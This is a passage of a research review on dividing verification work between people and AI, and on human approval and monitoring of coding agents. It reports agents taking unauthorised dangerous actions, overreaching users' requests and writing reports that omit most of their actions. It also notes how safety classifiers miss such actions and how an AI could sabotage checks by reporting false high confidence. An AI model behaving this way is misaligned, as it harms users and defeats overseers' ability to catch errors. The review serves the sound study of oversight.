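The evidence so far concerns single decisions, but reliance could also grow slowly as staff get used to a tool. *FAccT-Checked* (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026) argues that newsrooms can hand editorial authority to language models without deciding to. It defines this authority as the combination of the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result.

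The argument starts with language models' ability to imitate a newsroom's house style, which normally means that an editor has reviewed the text. Journalists may therefore assume that the text meets their professional standards when nobody has checked it. Generated explanations, such as a statement that the choice of sources "ensures balance", can add to this false security. Rewriting a draft may also take more effort than writing one from scratch, so the model's first version shapes the final one. Over time, the journalist becomes a checker of the model's work but remains responsible for it.

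It is plausible that journalists and investigators trust their tools too much, but Sorrentino and colleagues did not measure this in a newsroom. They reviewed 209 works published between 1955 and 2025 from journalism studies, human-computer interaction, and research on fairness and accountability. They present the result as an interpretation and acknowledge that another team might organise the same literature differently.

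Sorrentino and colleagues do cite some empirical signs of the drift. In some studies, journalists followed an algorithm's preferences even though they knew it was unreliable, because they felt pressure to be efficient. In others, experts who received ready-made suggestions produced fewer new ideas. Sorrentino and colleagues also point to the growing share of newsrooms that use AI for writing, analysis and personalisation, but a newsroom could use a model every day and still reject most of its suggestions. Better evidence would come from following the same editors for months and recording how often they overrule the model, including when it is wrong.

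An MIT Media Lab study followed 67 people who weren't journalists for a month as they judged news headlines and images, sometimes with an AI chatbot. They were 21% more accurate at spotting false information with its help, but their unaided performance on new items declined, according to Digital Watch's *MIT study warns of AI reliance in news verification*. If the same happened to professionals, they could lose some of the skill they need to notice when their software is wrong. But journalists practise far more than these participants did, and colleagues review their work.

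Newsrooms can also become dependent on the companies that supply their tools. For example, some fact-checkers who spoke to Warren and colleagues had used CrowdTangle to monitor social media until its owner, Meta, shut it down in August 2024 and offered a different product. Sorrentino and colleagues argue that small newsrooms are especially exposed because they have fewer resources to resist or negotiate.

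Editors do miss AI errors. The Sift's *Journalist's AI misuse* reports that *The New York Times* dropped a freelance journalist over undisclosed AI use after a reader noticed that the freelancer's book review resembled one in *The Guardian*. This failure was in writing, and a reader could catch it because the review was public. If a desk wrongly rejects a video, readers have no published piece to check.

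## How should the work be divided between the AI and the person?

A desk can divide the work by claim, with software settling some claims and people settling the others. It can also divide each check by task, with software looking for evidence and a person reaching the verdict. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried both arrangements on the same material.

### Sending people the uncertain items

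The study used 1,918 sentences that Gemini wrote in reply to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact verification judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as the correct answer.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, further trained on demonstrations by human raters. It split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and rated the whole sentence accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. On average, about 33 of those runs passed an automatic format check, and the AI's verdict was the majority answer among them. Its confidence was the share of them that gave that answer, from 0.5 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. This confidence was a fairly good guide to accuracy, because the AI was right more often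 when more of its runs agreed.

A majority vote of crowd workers was more accurate than the AI on the sentences where the AI's runs agreed least, which is a reason to involve people on those sentences. Across all sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, while crowd workers without AI help were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the AI's runs agreed, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%.

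The researchers therefore kept the AI's verdicts on the other 1,638 sentences and used people's verdicts on the 280. This is confidence-based routing, which they call hybridization. Its accuracy is

total accuracy = (share kept by the AI × AI's accuracy there) + (share sent to people × people's accuracy there).

The AI's overall score implies that it was right on about 92.4% of the sentences it kept, so the total is

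(0.854 × 92.4%) + (0.146 × 71.3%) ≈ 89.3%.

People had to check only 15% of the sentences, and their checks added about 30 correct verdicts to what the AI would have reached alone (p = 0.012).

Routing only uncertain sentences to people misses the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were on sentences where its confidence was above the threshold, so no person saw them. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. A desk that relies on routing needs another way to find these errors, such as checking a random sample of the items the AI decided alone.

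Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to inflate the result. The exact value probably matters little, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. They also give two different figures for the accuracy of the crowd's majority vote on the whole set, 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in an appendix. This discrepancy does not affect the calculation above, but it makes the crowd's disadvantage uncertain.

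### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

The researchers then asked whether the AI could help people with the 280 uncertain sentences, even though it was worse at them than people were. They divided the raters into ten groups. One group worked without AI help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. Raters who saw evidence, meaning the quotations the AI had selected with links to their sources, could also open the full search results.

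The table gives the accuracy of individual raters in eight of the groups. Where it has words instead of a number, they describe how the group compared with raters who had no help. "No clear change" means any difference was not statistically significant.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
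| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse | No clear change |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

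The figure of about 45% follows from the other two in its row. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Because the AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, the net effect was small:

(0.605 × 14.7) − (0.395 × 16.5) ≈ +2.4 points.

Evidence helped less when the AI was right, but there was no loss to subtract:

(0.605 × 8.0) + (0.395 × 2.5) ≈ +5.8 points.

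The 2.5-point gain when the AI was wrong could easily be chance. What matters is that accuracy did not fall.

One example from the study suggests why the two formats differ. The AI is checking whether strawberries provide a significant portion of the vitamin C a person needs. It finds one source that puts an adult's daily requirement at 40 mg and another that gives 58.8 mg for 100 grams of strawberries. With the full output, the rater reads that these numbers make strawberries a good source, next to the label "Accurate". Finished reasoning like this can sound just as convincing when the conclusion is wrong. A rater who sees only the evidence has to compare the two numbers, which takes some effort, but in doing so might notice that a source is about a different fruit.

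The AI's selection of quotations seems to have been the useful part, since raters took the longest with search results alone and were no more accurate. Software also checked that every quotation came word for word from the search results, so the AI could not invent a passage, though it could still choose a misleading one.

Evidence did no measurable harm in this experiment, but it could still be harmful. The researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. An AI can reach a wrong verdict from good quotations, so raters may often have seen sound evidence even when the AI was wrong. A harder test would sort sentences by the quality of the evidence. That would matter on a verification desk, where somebody may have planted the pages that the AI finds.

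In the debate format, raters saw two of the AI's full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges, is a well-known proposal for scalable oversight. Here it neither helped nor clearly hurt, but the test was weak. Each side had only one turn, so neither could answer the other. The researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. Raters also had twice as much text to read as in the next longest format, and many of them may have ignored it. In the earlier experiments that Jain and colleagues review, debate helped judges only when the debaters knew things the judge did not.

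The researchers also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they got at least 80% of their answers right. Overall accuracy did not rise significantly, and people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed its mistakes. This is another reason not to count on higher stakes to protect people from a persuasive wrong answer.

Finally, the researchers repeated the evidence format with 264 people, to get enough ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which gives

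(0.854 × 92.4%) + (0.146 × 84.5%) ≈ 91.2%.

Jain and colleagues report 91.3%, and rounding can explain the difference. The team of people and AI achieved complementarity, meaning it did better than either the AI alone (87.7%) or people alone.

Voting contributed a lot to this result. Individuals in the same group were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and total accuracy would have been about 89.8% if only one of them had judged each sentence. Few desks can ask five people to vote on every clip.

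### Practice changes what helps

The comparison between 89.3% and 91.3% is not quite fair. Anyone who had taken part in the earlier experiments could join the group of 264, so some of them had already practised the task, while the 89.3% came from unassisted raters in the first wave.

Results from a later wave suggest that practice mattered more than the evidence did. In that wave, individual raters without AI help were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. The totals below come from sending the 280 uncertain sentences to a majority vote of these practised raters.

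| What practised raters saw | Total accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 90.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a significant difference. On the 280 sentences, individual accuracy fell from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004) when raters saw the AI's full output with its confidence. Practised raters can presumably find much of the evidence themselves, so the AI's search adds less, but its verdict can still lead them to abandon a correct answer. Weaker raters may also have dropped out between the waves, which would raise the average even if no one had improved.

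Journalists on a verification desk probably resemble the practised raters more than the beginners. For them, the study supports routing more strongly than evidence-only assistance, because routing beat the AI alone in both the first and last waves. Showing only evidence looks safer than showing a verdict, but it may not make skilled checkers more accurate. It may not make them faster either, since every form of assistance increased the average time raters spent on a sentence.

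### Explanations are fast and evidence is slow

An older experiment did find that an AI explanation saves time but has a drawback. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some workers saw only the claim, some saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw a short ChatGPT explanation that included its verdict. Another group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one of why the claim was true and one of why it was false, much like a one-turn debate.

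| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The results are similar to those of the DeepMind study. Explanations with a verdict helped most when ChatGPT was right and did the most damage when it was wrong. Raw passages did better here than raw search results did in that study, perhaps because the ten passages usually contained the answer. Arguments for both sides protected people from ChatGPT's errors but took away much of the benefit when it was right.

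Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73%) as with explanations (74%), but people took 2.5 minutes per claim with passages and only 1 minute with explanations. In an hour, someone reading explanations would reach about 44 right verdicts and 15 wrong ones, compared with 17 right and 6 wrong for someone reading passages. Whether the extra right verdicts justify the extra wrong ones depends on how much harm a mistake does, as it did with the timing of advice. People given both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, so adding the explanation saved no time.

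ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people could have beaten both of those averages by accepting every verdict. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Si and colleagues did not route claims by confidence, so people spent most of their time on claims the AI had already got right.

People divide the work differently when they are free to choose. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 22 lay participants an article about the film industry, the data behind it, a table viewer, a chart builder and two AI tools. Nine mostly began with the AI and then confirmed its answer by hand, six began by hand, and four ran both in parallel. Many switched along the way. One participant relied on the AI at first, then moved to charts after the automatic check gave a wrong verdict. The researchers told participants that they were studying the process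 and not scoring correctness, so the study doesn't show which order works best.

### When the reviewers are busy

The raters in the DeepMind study were not in a hurry. They took about 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first wave (25 an hour) and about four minutes in the later waves (13 to 15 an hour). They were slower in the later waves partly because some of those experiments contained only the less certain sentences. The study did not vary the deadline, so its results don't show how routing would perform if each person had one minute. The experiments on time pressure suggest that a verdict on the screen would then influence people more.

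These speeds do make it possible to compare ways of using scarce staff. On the uncertain sentences,

net corrections per hour = sentences checked per hour × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy).

One person with evidence checks about 14.8 sentences an hour and is right on 75.1% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That is about 2.2 net corrections per hour of work. A vote of five people is right on 84.5%, but an hour of work covers about three sentences, which yields about 0.7 net corrections. While uncertain sentences are waiting, a desk corrects about three times as many errors with single checks as with votes. Votes make more sense for the few items where one mistake would be very serious.

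A fixed confidence threshold, like a fixed triage threshold, doesn't adjust to how busy people are. The desk could lower it as the queue grows, so that people get only the items where they are likely to improve most on the AI's verdict. It would then have to decide what to do with the rest. A verdict that is right 60% of the time is a poor basis for publishing, so holding those items may be better than accepting the AI's verdict.

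Computer scientists study this kind of problem as "learning to defer", in which software learns from experience whether to answer a case itself or pass it to an expert. Much of this research assumes the expert is always available and equally good all day, but several papers from 2026 drop that assumption. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses two problems that a verification desk also has. Deferred cases join a queue, so the burden of adding another depends on how many are already waiting, and the software receives the right answer only when the expert reaches the case.

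*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) addresses long-run limits on staffing and workload when the system must also learn who is good at which tasks. In the simulations in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026), experts come and go, and in the hardest setting an expert's accuracy can drift from perfect to chance. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes with the amount of work they have already done, and sets both a maximum and a minimum share of cases for people to handle. A minimum could also help verification desks, because staff who see very few cases may lose the practice that makes their judgment useful.

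These methods need data that newsrooms rarely collect, such as each person's accuracy late in a shift. Until a desk has that data, a simple rule that ranks items by the AI's uncertainty and the likely harm of a mistake probably works as well as an elaborate one.

### Letting the AI draft and people rate

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, divides the work by task on a very large scale. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. An algorithm picks the notes that a broad range of raters find helpful, and X displays them under the post. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, with only people rating them.

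X has since adopted this arrangement. AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of helpful notes shown, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). Most of the successful AI notes were on posts for which no person had proposed a note, so the AI mainly extended coverage. Breaking news generally moves fast and needs nuance, and people's notes continued to do well on both kinds of topic.

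*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compares notes by one AI writer with notes by people on the live platform. About 13% of the AI's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of people's notes, but raters rejected fewer of the AI's notes as unhelpful (1.1% compared with 4.1%). The AI submitted its notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. This may partly explain its lower success rate. The AI still had a higher success rate than about 85% of individual human writers.

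Successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to reach helpful status when the AI wrote them and 5.9 hours when people did, and both are too slow for a live desk. The delay also shows that the bottleneck has moved to rating, since an AI can write as many notes as anyone wants but volunteers have to rate them. X now uses models to steer ratings towards the notes most likely to succeed. This is triage again, and a good note that the model ranks low may never get enough ratings.

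*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, a newer format in which an AI drafts a note, people rate it and can suggest changes, and the AI revises it. The cycle repeats until the note has a stable helpful status or two weeks have passed. This uses more of people's knowledge than a vote does, and a newsroom could do something similar within minutes if the reviewers were already at their desks.

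However, a drafted note presents a conclusion and an argument for it, the kind of assistance that misled raters in the DeepMind study. Having many raters and requiring broad agreement offers some protection, because a note must convince people who want different things to be true. These safeguards protect less against a well-written mistake that nobody has a political reason to doubt. Helpfulness ratings wouldn't reveal such mistakes, since they measure what raters think of a note, not whether it is true.

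### Will people still add anything as the AI improves?

Most attempts to combine people and AI do not achieve complementarity, which means doing better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. They did better where people had outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI had outperformed people. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents conduct and update, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations. The comparison is demanding, since a team can do much better than people alone and still do worse than the AI.

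Routing can avoid this problem. The AI was better than people on the DeepMind sentences overall, so advice alone would probably not have produced complementarity. By setting aside the 280 sentences on which people were better, the researchers created the conditions under which Vaccaro and colleagues found gains. But routing only works if the AI's confidence identifies the items on which people are better and there are enough of them.

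Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured both on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, deceptive chatbot messages and unsafe plans for household robots. Unassisted people, voting in groups of three, were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The most that perfect routing can add is

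maximum gain = the smaller of (share where only people are right) and (share where only the AI is right).

These shares were 12.7% and 15.5%, so perfect routing would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. The routing methods the researchers tried achieved almost none of this gain. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The AI's confidence was often high when it was wrong. On the unsafe robot plans, for instance, Sonnet's answers were unanimous in 39 cases where people could have corrected it.

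People were less useful as a check on Sonnet when it assisted them. When Sonnet was wrong, unassisted groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and can't confirm that they assigned people at random, but the drop is large and fits the earlier experiments. They did not test showing people evidence without answers, which they suggest as a promising next step.

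In May 2026, several of the same researchers had reported even smaller gains with a model that was far more accurate than its human raters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of items and people on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items. Routing raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain the study had almost no chance of distinguishing from zero. On the deception-detection tasks, the AI's confidence predicted which of its answers were right no better than chance.

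The share of items where people can help should shrink as models improve, other things being equal, and one comparison from Shi and colleagues illustrates this. On 240 factual questions that require web searches, unassisted people were right 80.4% of the time and Sonnet 81.2%, and the best routing rule raised accuracy to 86.2%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.2% on the same questions, and the best rule for routing between it and the same people added only 0.4 points. This is one comparison among many, but it is the closest to a fact-checker's work, and newer models are stronger than either of these.

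The figures for all tasks may also overstate how much people can add in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which an AI scored below 70%, because people have little to correct when the AI is nearly always right. A desk would instead handle many easy items and a few hard ones.

A second AI would have been a poor substitute for the person in this study, because the two models shared blind spots, as similar detectors do. Sonnet's mistakes overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. Although Gemini was more accurate overall, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of tasks.

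Jain and colleagues also give a reason for keeping people involved that doesn't depend on average accuracy. A sufficiently capable AI might deliberately sabotage the checks it carries out, so developers could not rely on it to check itself or similar systems. Confidence-based routing would not prevent this, because the AI could approve a false claim and report high confidence, which would keep the item from reaching a person.

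## What happens when people must approve an agent's actions?

A fact-checker who accepts a wrong verdict may still catch the mistake before publication, but when an AI agent deletes a folder or sends a file to the wrong person, the harm is immediate. Many agents therefore ask a person for permission first.

Most of the evidence about approval requests concerns coding agents, which write software and run commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked by default for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people who have to approve many actions in a row start to pay less attention.

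Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their diligence, so the share who read requests carefully may be lower.

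Some users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

### One dangerous command per session

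Anthropic tested how well people review these prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. Anthropic then ran the same commands through an automated classifier.

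The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, the share stopped would have been

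(937 + 6) ÷ 1,053 ≈ 89.6%,

which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier achieved alone.

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only about 5% of those it allowed, where human review was most needed. If testers and the classifier had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, instead of 6. Both probably missed some commands because they resembled routine ones.

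Testers also blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but part of it could also come from differences between testers, since each met only one planted command. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may make up more of the later group.

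The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants it to work for longer without interruption, so the company had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and less reason to read each command closely. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked far too much could have scored well. Still, even if people were four times as vigilant on their own projects, they would catch about 54% of the commands, well short of 89%.

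Data from real use suggest the same pattern, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

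Anthropic made automated screening the default on several plans on 14 August. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

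### Why do people approve so much?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people approve single requests by reflex, but the two rates could differ even if people read everything. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, an attentive user who rejected only those would still approve 99.9% of commands. People can also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers do some of their oversight before the agent starts, by revising its plan and configuring it to avoid mistakes they expect.

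Another possible reason is that users often learn too little from the command they are asked to approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent had blanket approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few reports involved both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't tell from it what the script will do.

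*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better prompts help. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows, which a reviewer can't tell from the request alone.

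The experiment had 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
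| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference of 7.9 points is uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The consequence display showed what would happen, but not whether that would break the user's rule. In that respect, it resembles the evidence-only assistance that helped inexperienced raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study.

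Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, reviewing 100 requests would take about 55 minutes with the consequence display and 27 with the short description. The extra time may be worthwhile for a few important actions, but hardly for every command.

Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that unsafe requests were common in Hossain and colleagues' study, and people who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks and participants also differed, so this comparison can't show how much rarity matters.

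If routine prompts dull people's attention, removing them should make people more careful with the remaining prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small test of this idea, in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

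People who had to approve all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the overreach. In another group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the person. This group blocked only 53.9% of the overreach. Filtering out the routine requests did not make people more careful, although 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the assistant's requests. They blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, and they had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

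Some of these approvals may have been sensible. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan counts both as overreach because the user had asked for neither, but many people would welcome the phone call.

### Habit or justified trust?

People who approve more over time may be getting careless, or they may have learned that the agent is reliable. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of each in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The 400 reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

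They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review by the end, and those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence of habituation, in which people respond less to something they see repeatedly. But reviewers also have less to comment on when they find fewer faults. The agents were updated during the period, and the study did not measure code quality directly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found a change in reviewers' behaviour, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews.

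*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes the stronger claim that overseeing agents weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Approval records can't confirm or refute this, because they don't show which approvals were mistakes.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. On two of the tasks, the researchers planted a fault in the agent's code that the available checks did not reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 attempts (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

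A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task on which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but one task with correct code seems to have been enough for many people to relax again.

Feedback may have a longer effect. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden faults they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice could account for some of the increase. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results, but skill in the programming language was. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults, compared with 17% for beginners.

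### How software screens an agent's actions

Anthropic's automated screening works like triage on a verification desk, except that the software also makes most of the final decisions. Anthropic lets the agent read files and make edits within a project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can undo the edits. Most other actions, including commands and anything that reaches outside the project, go to the screening classifier.

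The classifier starts with a quick filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the filter allows an action, the agent goes ahead. If the filter blocks it, the model considers the same information again, reasoning step by step, and its second answer is final.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic left out the agent's explanations of what it is doing because an agent could persuasively justify a dangerous action. The AI's reasoning misled human raters in much the same way in the DeepMind study.

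Anthropic published test results for the system in March 2026. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

| Stage | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning stage cut false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also let through more dangerous actions. The miss rate is imprecise, because about 9 misses in 52 cases is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 30%.

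In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. The August experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which may be why the classifier missed fewer of them (11%).

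The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that no one noticed. This selection also suggests that attentive people may be more useful than the August experiment implies, since employees may have refused some of the actions the classifier missed.

As with a desk's filter, most blocks will be false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, only about one block in six would stop a dangerous action. A wrong block does little harm in this design, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent must stop and ask a person.

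In March, Anthropic said the system was a great improvement on having no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people review actions that carefully, at least by the fiftieth prompt.

### Monitoring instead of approving

People who stop approving individual actions may still supervise the agent in other ways. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of turns (continuous stretches of the agent's work), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

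Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary. It advises against rules that require human approval of every action, arguing that they would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

The figures are consistent with that account, but they aren't evidence that monitoring catches dangerous actions. People most often interrupted to add missing technical context or make a correction (32%). In 17% of cases, the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt, so the rise in interruptions is partly a result of the change in settings.

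The agent contributes to oversight by asking questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. A question draws attention to a specific uncertainty, which a stream of similar approval prompts can't do. Questions don't help, though, when the agent is confident but wrong.

Monitoring also depends on what people can see. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of an agent that carries out tasks on the web. In one task, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The final answer was wrong in 10 of 12 attempts, although participants could read a record of the agent's steps and inspect its screenshots.

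The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. Those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

Reading only the agent's closing summary would be quicker still, but *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that coding agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Watching the agent continuously also has drawbacks. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants did eight web tasks themselves and supervised an agent on another eight. According to research that Hossain and colleagues cite, supervising an agent can help people avoid manipulative page designs, but it can also narrow their attention and add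 to their mental load.

### A newsroom agent

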